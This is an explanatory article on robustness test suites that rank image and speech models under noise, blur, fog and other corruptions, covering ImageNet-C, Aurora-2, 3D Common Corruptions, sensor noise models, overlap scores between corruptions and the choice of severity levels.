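# Robustness test suites for ranking trained models under noise and distortion

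## What a robustness test suite measures

A robustness test suite is a fixed collection of altered inputs for measuring how well a trained machine-learning model keeps working when input quality falls. Its builders start from test data with known correct answers, add noise, blur, fog or another distortion at several strengths, and run many models on the result. They get an error rate for each model under each distortion, and usually a ranking of the models. Researchers have built such suites for photographs, speech, text and 3D sensor readings, and the most developed ones test image classifiers.

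An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program's labels mostly match those that people gave to a large set of example images. ImageNet, the usual collection in this field, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. To find out whether the classifier also works on new pictures, the developers run it on a held-out test set of images not used in training. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and its clean error is the share it gets wrong. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a clean error of 43.5% for AlexNet, a 2012 network, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. Newer models have long surpassed both,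 but the published results for these two illustrate the method well.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a test photograph of a fire engine, and a program then adds artificial fog to the picture. A person can still see a fire engine, so the correct label does not change. The fog is a corruption, which is a change to an input, by noise or distortion, that is meant to leave the correct answer the same and is not tailored to any model. A corruption's strength is called its severity, and most suites use three to five fixed levels. Each combination of corruption and severity, such as fog at severity 3, is one condition. A suite is a list of conditions, and for each one the testers alter every image in the test set and count the errors again.

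In a corruption test, every foggy image has a clean original that shows the same object from the same angle and has the same label, so testers can attribute any rise in error to the fog. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) identifies this one-to-one match as a difference between corruption tests and most other tests on unfamiliar data. A set of drawings, for instance, differs from a set of photographs in many ways at once, and the drawings have no clean originals.

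### Average case and worst case

In machine learning the word "robustness" often refers to something else, namely resistance to deliberate attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two meanings side by side. Let $f$ be the classifier, let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the distribution $D$ that supplied the training images, and let $C$ be a set of corruptions that the classifier did not meet in training. Corruption robustness is then

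$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

The formula reads from the inside out. If $c$ is fog, $c(x)$ is the foggy photograph and $f(c(x))$ is the label that the classifier gives it. The probability $\mathbb{P}$ is the share of photographs that still get the right label in fog, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that share over all the corruptions in the set. For adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation:

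$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is a small budget that the size must stay under. The formula takes a minimum instead of an average, so it gives the accuracy that remains under the most damaging change the budget allows. As written, it applies a single $\delta$ to all images, but an attacker more often computes a separate one for each image, using knowledge of the particular model.

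Average accuracy under random noise and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose that for every photograph, one noise pattern in a thousand makes the classifier fail. Its average accuracy under random noise is 99.9%, but an attacker who can always find the bad pattern reduces its accuracy to zero. The two measures also cover different changes. Thick fog alters almost every pixel by far more than the limit usually set for adversarial changes, so a model that withstands every change within that limit may still fail on a photograph of a fire engine in fog.

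A training method can fail against a determined attacker and still help with everyday disturbances. Adversarial logit pairing is a training method that its inventors designed as a defence against attacks, but other researchers soon found a way around it. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found that a ResNet-50 trained with it was much steadier under small ordinary changes such as a slight tilt or a little blur. Its predictions flipped between nearly identical frames at a rate 41% lower than those of the same network trained without it. This result comes from one model on small images, and it measures steadiness, not accuracy in fog or heavy noise.

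These robustness test suites measure the first quantity, the average. Dodge and Karam (2016) gave the practical reason for this choice in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. A deployed system is unlikely to encounter carefully computed noise, and much more likely to encounter flaws that arise when a camera takes a picture or a network transmits it. This argument is good for a camera in bad weather but weaker where someone gains from fooling the model. In those settings, a high corruption ranking is not evidence of safety.

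Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness weights corruptions by roughly their real-world frequency, so common ones count for more. Nobody knows these frequencies in general, so suites mostly simplify the definition by giving each corruption on their list the same weight. The resulting average describes performance on the listed corruptions and does not predict accuracy in any particular setting.

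### The drop in accuracy and the retention ratio

The simplest measure of damage is the drop in accuracy, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the corruption. The retention ratio divides the second by the first:

$$\text{retention ratio}=\frac{\text{accuracy under the corruption}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% on clean images to 18.1% on the foggy images in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, averaged over five severities. That is a loss of 38.4 percentage points and a retention ratio of 0.32. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to about 46%, a loss of about 30 points and a retention ratio of 0.60. By either measure, ResNet-50 is more robust to fog.

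Under Gaussian noise, a random speckle over all the pixels, the two measures rank the models differently. AlexNet falls from 56.5% to 11.4% and ResNet-50 from 76.1% to about 29%. ResNet-50 now has the larger drop, 47 points against 45, but also the higher retention ratio, 0.38 against 0.20. AlexNet's drop is smaller simply because its clean accuracy was lower. The retention ratio can also mislead, because a classifier that guesses at random is equally accurate on clean and distorted images and so scores a perfect 1. Neither measure is very informative without the clean accuracy.

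### The profile and the ranking

The table below shows a small part of Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for several models on ImageNet-C, their suite of 15 corruptions at five severities each. The entries are error rates in percent. Error rates under corruption are averages over the five severities, calculated from published ratios and accurate to about half a percentage point. The last column gives the mean corruption error (mCE), a summary score over all 15 corruptions. Lower scores are better, and AlexNet's score is 100 by definition.

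| Model | Clean error | Gaussian noise | Fog | Pixelation | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 89 | 82 | 72 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 79 | 61 | 73 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 77 | 64 | 57 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 71 | 54 | 55 | 76.7 |

A suite produces a robustness profile for each model and a ranking of the models, and the table contains both. A profile is the model's error rates over all the conditions, before any averaging. A full ImageNet-C profile has 75 entries, and each row of the table shows only a small part of one. The ranking comes from reducing each profile to one number and sorting the models by it.

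An average score can hide differences that matter for a particular use. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, ranks above VGG-19, a 19-layer network from the University of Oxford, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 84.7 against 88.9, where lower is better. Yet VGG-19 makes fewer errors on clean images and in fog, so it would be the better choice for a camera on a foggy coast. Of the other 14 corruptions, VGG-19 beats ResNet-18 only on brightness changes. About a third of the mCE gap comes from pixelated images, on which VGG-19 does worse than even AlexNet. The ranking is correct as an average, but that part of the gap matters little to a buyer whose cameras never produce pixelated images.

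ResNet-50, by contrast, has the lowest error in every column, so it would rank first under any weighting of these columns. Whether a ranking can replace the profiles therefore depends on the models being compared. If each of two models has lower error than the other under some conditions, their order depends on which conditions the suite's builders included.

### Where the practice came from

Speech researchers were working this way long before ImageNet-C. According to ISLRN's registry entry for the data, *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014), the Aurora project set out to establish a worldwide standard for the software that a speech recogniser uses to turn sound into a compact set of features. In the planned systems, a phone would compute these features and send them to a server for recognition. The European telecommunications standards body ETSI adopted the work and needed a common test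 in background noise to choose between candidate programs. Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce presented the test framework in Paris in September 2000.

The test, Aurora-2, consists of recordings of spoken digits with real noises mixed in at fixed signal-to-noise ratios, from 20 decibels down to −5 in steps of 5, plus a clean version. At 0 decibels the speech and the noise have equal power, and at −5 the noise has about three times the power of the speech. The ratios serve as severities and the noises as corruptions. According to *Adversarial Multi-Task Deep Learning for Noise-Robust Voice Activity Detection* (2022), test set A has the same four noises as the noisy training data (subway, babble, car and exhibition hall), while test set B has four that are not in the training data (restaurant, street, airport and train station).

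Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001) in effect published a robustness profile in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*. With their noise-removal method in front of a recogniser trained on clean speech, word accuracy in car noise fell from 98.96% with no noise to 94.24% at 10 decibels, 62.39% at 0 and 26.25% at −5. Accuracy in babble was lower, at 49.24% at 0 decibels. They had tuned the method on the noises of set A, where it removed 66% of the unaided recogniser's word errors. It removed only 57% on set B, so testing only on familiar noises would have overstated the method's benefit.

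Aurora-2 is still in use. Djeffal, Kheddar and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition*, compared five types of network on it, and the best reached 98.94% on clean speech and 91.21% on noisy speech. The noisy-speech figure looks strong beside those of 2001, but the noise went no higher than the 5-decibel level. The test recordings also came from the same pool as the training recordings, with the same four noises, so the figure measures how well a network learns known noises more than how it copes with new ones.

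Vision researchers came to the subject later. In 2016 Dodge and Karam tested four networks on 10,000 ImageNet images under blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression, each at nine or more levels. All four networks coped with compression until the quality became very low, but did badly under blur and noise. VGG-16 did best for every distortion at every level, so in this case the profiles and the ranking agreed. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) extended such tests to motion blur, defocus blur and mixtures of blur and noise.

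These results left open whether the models were at fault, since heavy noise may have destroyed the information needed to identify the images. Dodge and Karam had noted that people could still easily recognise images on which the networks scored below 20%, but they had not measured human performance. Two 2017 studies measured it by giving people the same task as the networks.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to tell ten breeds of dog apart. People and networks did about equally well on clean images, but people did far better on blurred and noisy ones, even when the networks had extra training on the same distortion. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed observers in a laboratory each picture for a fifth of a second and had them choose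 one of 16 categories. VGG-16 was more accurate than the observers on clean images, but under moderate random noise its accuracy fell from 89.91% to 44.02%, while theirs fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%. AlexNet fell from 70.00% to 19.29%. The retention ratio was 0.93 for the observers and 0.49 for VGG-16. The human figures are rough because only five observers took part, one of them an author of the study, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. It means that noise of this strength left most of the information in the images intact.

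Readers of the early studies could not compare networks from different papers, because each group picked its own images and distortions. Even Dodge and Karam changed their settings between papers, using noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 in 2016 and 40 to 200 in 2017. Hendrycks and Dietterich offered ImageNet-C, a single published set of corrupted images on which anyone could run a model, as a remedy for "moving goal posts and result cherry picking."

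## Choosing the noises and distortions

Many later image suites copy all or part of the ImageNet-C list of 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions they considered common in ordinary photographs, and they wanted enough variety that a gain on the suite would indicate a general gain in robustness. They sorted the corruptions into four families, each with a common cause or effect. In the table below, the physical causes come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the operations come from the code in yamle, a Python library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C program.

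| Family | Corruption | Physical cause | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random value to every pixel |
| Noise | Shot noise | Light arriving as separate photons | Redraws each pixel as a random photon count |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets a random share of values to minimum or maximum |
| Blur | Defocus | Lens out of focus | Averages each pixel over a disc |
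| Blur | Frosted glass | Frosted windows or panels | Blurs, swaps nearby pixels at random, blurs again |
| Blur | Motion | Fast-moving camera | Averages each pixel along a line |
| Blur | Zoom | Camera rushing toward an object | Averages the picture with enlarged copies of it |
| Weather | Snow | Snowfall | Whitens the picture and adds random streaks |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Blends in a photograph of frost |
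| Weather | Fog | Fog | Blends in a random cloud pattern |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | Makes every pixel lighter |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting, or the object's colour | Pulls every pixel toward the picture's average |
| Digital | Elastic | None given | Stretches or shrinks small regions |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution picture | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again |
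| Digital | JPEG | Lossy compression | Saves the picture at low quality |

The boundaries between families are loose. For example, ImageNet-C counts brightness as weather, while Wang and colleagues list it as digital. The list also has gaps that aren't obvious from the names. The brightness corruption only lightens a picture and the contrast corruption only lowers contrast, so nothing on the list simulates dusk.

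Real fog and snow vary even at a fixed intensity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. Each foggy picture, for example, has its own fog pattern. They also published an extra corruption for each family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation), so developers can check their models without using the 15 corruptions in the test. They stored the pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

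### How a program makes noise, blur and haze

Let $x$ be the value of a pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x'$ its value after the corruption. Gaussian noise adds a random number $n$ from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = x + n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The program draws a new $n$ for every pixel and colour channel, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. In the yamle code, $\sigma$ rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5, where a typical error is more than a third of the distance from black to white.

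Shot noise imitates the arrival of light in separate photons. A sensor pixel that should collect 30 photons sometimes collects 25 and sometimes 36. The program draws such a count from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random arrivals, and converts it back to a pixel value:

$$x' = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x).$$

The constant $c$ is the number of photons that a fully white pixel would collect on average. A Poisson count with mean $cx$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{cx}$, so the noise in $x'$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{x/c}$. At severity 1, $c$ is 60, and a mid-grey pixel collects 30 photons on average with a standard deviation of 5.5, or 0.09 on the pixel scale. At severity 5, $c$ is 3, and the same pixel collects 1.5 photons on average with a standard deviation of 0.41 on the pixel scale.

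Impulse noise sets each value to 0 with probability $p/2$, sets it to 1 with probability $p/2$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The probability $p$ ranges from 3% to 27%, so most values stay the same.

Most blurs are convolutions. A convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and a small grid of weights called the kernel, $k$, fixes the shape of that average:

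$$x'(u)=\sum_{v}k(v)\,x(u-v),\qquad \sum_{v}k(v)=1.$$

Here $u$ is a position in the picture and $v$ runs over the positions in the kernel. Defocus blur uses a disc-shaped kernel, 3 to 10 pixels in radius, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc. Motion blur uses a line-shaped kernel at a random angle. The kernel weights sum to 1, so blur removes detail without changing overall brightness.

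Haze needs one more quantity, the distance to the object. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical model:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}.$$

$J$ is the clear picture, $I$ is the hazy one, and $A$ is the colour of the light that the haze scatters toward the camera. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance $d$ or the thickness of the haze $\beta$ increases. With $\beta$ at 0.02 per metre, 61% of the light from a fire engine 25 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% from one 150 metres away.

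The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance. Its program adds a random cloud pattern to the picture and scales the sum down. This is equivalent to the haze formula with the cloud pattern in place of $A$ and the same $t$ at every pixel. Here $t = m/(m+c)$, where $m$ is the brightest value in the picture and $c$ is the fog strength, from 1.5 to 3. If $m$ is 1, then $t$ is 0.40 at severity 1 and 0.25 at severity 5. A model's fog score in ImageNet-C therefore measures how it handles low contrast and a cloudy overlay, which only partly resembles seeing through fog.

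### Three ways to draw up a list

Teams most often choose corruptions by convention. A team that uses the ImageNet-C list can compare its results with those of many other papers and avoid suspicion of picking distortions that suit its own model. Teams often use only part of the list. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, used three of the 15 corruptions. It kept Gaussian noise as the only noise type because the noises act so similarly, and JPEG compression because it was the most realistic corruption on the list. It also kept defocus blur but dropped zoom and motion blur, which may change what a picture means.

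Whether a distortion leaves the correct answer unchanged can depend on the task. An elastic distortion rarely changes the correct label for an image of a fire engine. But an object detector must also draw a box around the object, and the distortion moves the object without moving the reference box. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, warn that part of a detector's loss under elastic distortion comes from this mismatch.

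A buyer can't assume that the list fits a particular camera just because it is conventional. The alternative is to start from the domain of use, the stated range of inputs and conditions in which the system is meant to work, and break it down. Becker and colleagues offer a scheme for this that sorts distortions by the stage at which they arise (the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing and compression software, or the transfer of data) and, separately, by visible effect, such as noise, blur or altered colour. For a camera on a foggy coast, the list would include fog, spray and dusk from the environment, salt on the lens, heavy compression by the software, and data lost over a radio link, but not frosted glass.

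Sorting distortions by cause as well as appearance matters because those that look alike can behave differently. Defocus depends on the aperture and the distance to the object, motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, and smoothing by camera software is often uniform across the picture. A detector that copes with a suite's Gaussian blur may still fail under any of these. The approach is limited because someone has to think of every condition in advance, and two teams may break down the same domain differently.

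Records of failures in the field can reveal distortions that a test's designers did not think of. Becker and colleagues tested an object detector, YOLOv10-m, on 5,000 photographs using 16 failures of real cameras and their electronics, 19 distortions in the style of ImageNet-C, and 24 from research on how people judge picture quality. The camera failures produced abrupt breakdowns that the usual synthetic corruptions did not represent well. However, field records are biased because they contain only failures that someone noticed and wrote down, and a new product has none. Engineers must also recreate each failure in software if they want a clean original for every damaged picture.

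A team can combine these approaches by running the conventional list for comparison with other models and adding conditions drawn from its own domain and fault reports, as long as it reports the two scores separately.

### Adding scene depth

Kar and colleagues designed corruptions to match the geometry of the scene. Their suite, 3D Common Corruptions, has 20 corruptions. Most need a depth map, which gives the distance to the object at each pixel, and some need a full 3D model of the scene.

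To imitate a lens with a narrow range of focus, the program cuts the picture into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and recombines them. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a path, fills in the areas the movement uncovers, and averages the resulting views. Near objects then smear more than distant ones, as they do from a moving car, whereas ImageNet-C smears every pixel equally. With a 3D model of the scene, the program can also add a flash or cast shadows, tilt the camera, or move it until one object partly hides another.

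Ordinary photographs come without depth maps, so Kar and colleagues used another network, MiDaS, to estimate them. To find out how much the estimates affect results, they made 1,280 corrupted pictures once with true depth and once with estimated depth, and compared a model's errors on the two versions. The correlation was 0.79, strong enough for the method to be usable on ImageNet. Some corruptions require 3D models of the scenes, however, so the list for ImageNet is shorter. The version in Wang and colleagues' survey has 12 corruptions.

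The evidence that the focus effects are realistic is indirect. Kar and colleagues had too few labelled photographs with real focus errors, so they compared their effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program, on 200 images. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, clearly higher than the correlation for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. Both sets are simulated, so the result supports the claim that using depth improves the simulation, but it doesn't show how closely the simulation matches real photographs.

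They also checked whether the new corruptions merely repeat the old ones. Using a subset of both lists, they correlated the errors that each pair of corruptions caused in a model that estimates which way surfaces face. The mean correlation was 0.32 between pairs within the ImageNet-C list, 0.28 within the new list and 0.30 across the two. The new corruptions therefore add information, but a difference of 0.04 is weak support for the further claim that they vary more among themselves than the ImageNet-C corruptions do.

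Models ranked in broadly the same order on ImageNet-C and its 3D version, with some exceptions. For example, ANT and AugMix, two methods for training robust classifiers, did about equally well on the 3D version, but ANT had the better mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. ANT trains a network on noise that another network has learned to make confusing, and AugMix trains a network on blends of randomly altered copies of each picture.

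### Adding a real sensor

Scene depth improves the fog and the blur. For noise, the missing ingredient is the camera. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is equally strong in a black shadow and a white wall, and *SNIC* (2025), a project that calibrates noise models for particular cameras, rejects this kind of noise as physically unrealistic for digital sensors. In a common sensor model, the variance of the noise has two parts:

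$$\mathrm{Var}(n)=a\,x+b.$$

The term $ax$ is shot noise, which grows with the light, and $b$ is the noise that the electronics produce even in darkness. Suppose $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.0001. A bright pixel at 0.81 has noise of about 0.09, a ninth of its value. A dark pixel at 0.01 has noise of only 0.014, but that is more than its value, so detail in the shadows disappears first.

The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the exposure. *SNIC* measures the electronic part of the noise from dark frames, taken with no light reaching the sensor, and calibrates the shot noise separately. Kar and colleagues used a simpler method, applying noise of the same general form to finished pictures. Their low-light corruption darkens the picture before adding the noise, which partly reproduces the dimness of a real low-light scene.

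Where noise enters also matters. A camera's software converts the sensor's readings into a viewable picture, and each step can add distortions. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) writes the whole conversion as a function $F$, so a real noisy photograph is $F(x_0+n)$, where $x_0$ is the ideal sensor reading and $n$ is the noise. A suite that adds noise to finished pictures produces $F(x_0)+n$ instead. The two can look quite different, because the software may smooth fine speckle into blotches or magnify it when it brightens a dark scene.

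*RAW-Adapter* (2025) applies its corruptions to the sensor data, before any conversion. Its suite, RAW-Bench, includes poor light, weather, blur, sensor noise, damaged sensors and differences in colour response between cameras. It leaves out faults of the conversion itself, such as a wrong white balance. The approach needs raw sensor files, which ImageNet lacks because its pictures came from the web as finished images. A team that knows which camera it will deploy has good reason to collect such files. The gain is smaller for a general ranking of classifiers, because a noise model calibrated on one camera is a poor guide to the noise of another.

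### Balance and coverage

If three noises in a suite test the same ability, an equal-weight average counts that ability three times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* that suite builders had mostly picked corruptions arbitrarily, and proposed a way to measure which ones duplicate each other.

They say that two corruptions overlap when robustness to one goes with robustness to the other. To measure the overlap of corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train three copies of the same network. The standard copy, $s$, trains on clean pictures only. Copy $m_1$ trains on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with $c_1$, and copy $m_2$ on a mixture with $c_2$. They then test all three copies on clean pictures and on both corruptions, and compute the retention ratio $R$ for each. The overlapping score is

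$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The left-hand fraction is the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_2$. The right-hand fraction is the same with $c_1$ and $c_2$ swapped. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions with no transfer in either direction score 0.

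Invented retention ratios for a noise and a blur show the arithmetic:

| Network | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trained on noise | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained on blur | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Training on blur raises the blur ratio by 0.40, and training on noise raises it by 0.10, a quarter as much. Training on noise raises the noise ratio by 0.50, and training on blur raises it by 0.10, a fifth as much. The overlapping score is the average of 0.25 and 0.20, or 0.225. Because the score is an average, it can hide the direction of the transfer. If training on noise helped with blur but training on blur hurt performance on noise by an equal fraction, the score would be 0.

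Laugros and colleagues computed the overlap score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using two types of network. Both networks gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly.

They then split the list into the eight corruptions that contributed most to the overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. On each group they compared a standard ResNet-50 with four published models already known to do well on ImageNet-C. One used ANT and another used AugMix. The third, SIN+IN, added copies of photographs repainted in the style of artworks to its training data, and the fourth, DeepAugment, added pictures distorted by deliberately damaged image-processing networks. The scores below are error rates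 as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The four methods gained 10 to 22 points on the overlapping group but only 5 to 10 on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C, which gives extra weight to blur and noise and which the developers of ANT, AugMix and DeepAugment used to judge their progress. This is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. The standard network also had more room to improve on the overlapping group, and SIN+IN, which Laugros and colleagues do not count among the methods designed for common corruptions, also gained about twice as much on that group as on the rest.

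The imbalance can decide a ranking. ANT beats AugMix by 6 points on the overlapping group and loses by 3 on the rest, so ANT ranks higher whenever the overlapping group has more than a third of the total weight. In ImageNet-C it has 8/15. If a suite counted those eight corruptions as one, their share would fall to an eighth and AugMix would rank higher, at about 65 to 67.

Coverage is separate from balance. In Laugros and colleagues' terms, a suite covers a corruption if robustness to the suite implies robustness to that corruption. They measured how much other corruptions, such as rain and shear, overlap with each of the 15 in ImageNet-C, and found two, border and obstruction, that overlap with none of them. Border paints a frame 10 to 45 pixels thick around the picture in one random shade. Obstruction fills a random square, 50 to 120 pixels wide, with one random shade. The pictures are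 224 pixels wide, so the square hides 5% to 29% of the area.

SIN+IN, ANT and DeepAugment did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both border and obstruction (the last two columns of the table). AugMix did slightly better on border and no better on obstruction. DeepAugment was the best of the five on ImageNet-C but the worst on these two distortions. The ImageNet-C ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a buyer whose cameras get dirt on the lens.

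### Should a suite include only corruptions that do not overlap?

Laugros and colleagues suggested adding a corruption to a suite only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. Every addition would then test something new, and no ability would count twice.

Following the rule takes a lot of computing. Laugros and colleagues trained thirty networks to get the two sets of scores, which took two weeks on one GPU. Each candidate corruption needs its own network for every architecture, so a longer list means more networks to train. The builders of a major suite can manage this, but it is a serious obstacle for a team that wants to test a few models before a purchase. The scores also come from convolutional networks trained on small datasets, so a team ranking other kinds of model would have to assume that the scores apply to them or train its own networks.

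A bigger objection is that the rule can remove corruptions that matter in use. Applied strictly to ImageNet-C, it might leave only one of the nine texture-damaging corruptions. A camera at night produces both noise and motion blur, and its owner needs both error rates even if they tend to rise and fall together across models. Corruptions can also partly overlap without being redundant. In the worked case above, training on noise brought only a quarter of the possible improvement on blur, so a noise score would be a poor substitute for a blur test.

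Later results from the same group also weaken the strict rule. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) started from 40 candidate corruptions and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into six categories by their overlapping scores. Five categories had a recognisable theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions in the same category had a mean correlation of 0.67, against 0.10 for corruptions in different categories. This is good evidence that the overlapping score measures something real, because most of the models had not been trained on these corruptions.

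They then built a thousand random suites for each design and measured how well the accuracy drop on a suite matched the drop on five collections of unfamiliar pictures, including sketches and objects in odd positions. Suites that drew on more categories matched better. With six corruptions per suite, the mean correlation was 0.668 for two categories, 0.694 for three and 0.716 for all six. Balanced suites also matched better. Among suites of 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 when every category had two members to 0.680 for the most lopsided suites. But adding more members to every category, which the strict rule forbids, also improved the match, from 0.716 with one corruption per category to 0.748 with three.

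These differences are modest, and sketches are a poor stand-in for fog or a dirty lens. Still, the results suggest that averaging within each category and then across categories is better than excluding everything that overlaps. A suite can then keep several noises and several blurs, which preserves the detail in the robustness profile, without letting the largest category dominate the ranking. Neither ImageNet-C nor 3D Common Corruptions does this, and Kar and colleagues name the lack of explicit balancing as a limitation of their suite.

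### Combined corruptions

Most suites apply one corruption at a time, but a photograph taken from a moving car at dusk is dark, blurred and noisy at once. When a program combines corruptions, the result can depend on their order. Blur applied after noise averages much of the noise away. A disc-shaped kernel with a radius of 3 pixels averages 29 of them, which cuts the strength of independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{29}$, or about 5.4. Noise at severity 5 would end up weaker than unblurred noise at severity 1. Noise added after the blur keeps its full strength. In a camera, the lens and the movement blur the light before the sensor adds its noise, so the realistic order is blur followed by noise.

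Combining corruptions greatly increases the number of test conditions, which gives builders a practical reason to leave combinations out. Ordered pairs of different ImageNet-C corruptions, each at five severities, would make 5,250 conditions instead of 75, and triples would make many more. Suites that do include combinations therefore use a small set of corruptions or test a sample of the combinations. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) has 69 image sets, with rotation and two kinds of noise applied alone and in pairs. *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions* (2024) presents a suite for drones that track objects, which adds composite corruptions to the usual single ones. Wang and colleagues describe a suite called CCC, which combines the ImageNet-C corruptions in random pairs whose severities change gradually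 over time.

*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) stacked the most distortions on a single picture. It used six simple changes, including blur, impulse noise and a 90-degree rotation, and tested networks on 160 combinations of two to six of them. The networks had trained only on clean pictures and on the six changes one at a time. This design tests whether a network can combine what it has learned separately. It is less useful for predicting performance in the field, because cameras rarely produce pictures that are inverted, swirled and rotated all at once.

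Many random combinations of distortions never occur in practice. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) instead starts from the causes of distortions, namely the lighting, exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. In poor light, a camera uses a longer exposure and a higher sensitivity, so blur and noise appear together in the proportions that the camera produces. The method uses pictures from the domain of use to estimate how much each cause affects a model. It needs a diagram of which factors influence which, and errors in the diagram could mislead the audit, although the paper reports that the method tolerates them.

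Results are harder to interpret when distortions are combined. If accuracy falls on dark, blurred and noisy pictures, a tester cannot tell from the error rate alone which of the three to fix. Becker and colleagues used single distortions in their main experiments so that they could isolate the effect of severity. A suite with combinations still needs to test each distortion separately, at matching severities, so that testers can see whether a mixture does more damage than its parts.

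## Setting severity and running many models on equal terms

After choosing the corruptions, a suite's builders have to decide how strong to make each one. Severity can change a ranking, because two models may do equally well in thin fog and very differently in thick fog. Testers then have to run every model the same way, or their results will mix differences in procedure with differences between the models.

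### Levels chosen by eye

The easiest way to set severity is to try several settings, look at the images, and keep a few that range from mild to severe. The resulting severity numbers give only the order of the levels within each corruption, so fog at severity 3 and noise at severity 3 may not be equally difficult. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the corruptions in ImageNet-C differ in difficulty, and they adjust for this only when they turn error rates into a score.

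Levels chosen by eye are also hard to dispute with evidence. A critic who thinks the strongest fog is unrealistically thick has no figure to compare with a weather record.

### Levels tied to a measurement

Builders can instead tie each severity level to an image statistic or a physical unit. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests models that search drone images for missing people, uses a statistic for each corruption where possible, such as average brightness for low light or edge strength for motion blur. An automated check tested whether the statistic's mean over 20 fixed images moved steadily in the expected direction from severity 1 to severity 3. Eight of the nine corruptions passed. Rain had no usable statistic because the streaks add edges while the added blur removes them, so its levels depend on settings such as the number of streaks.

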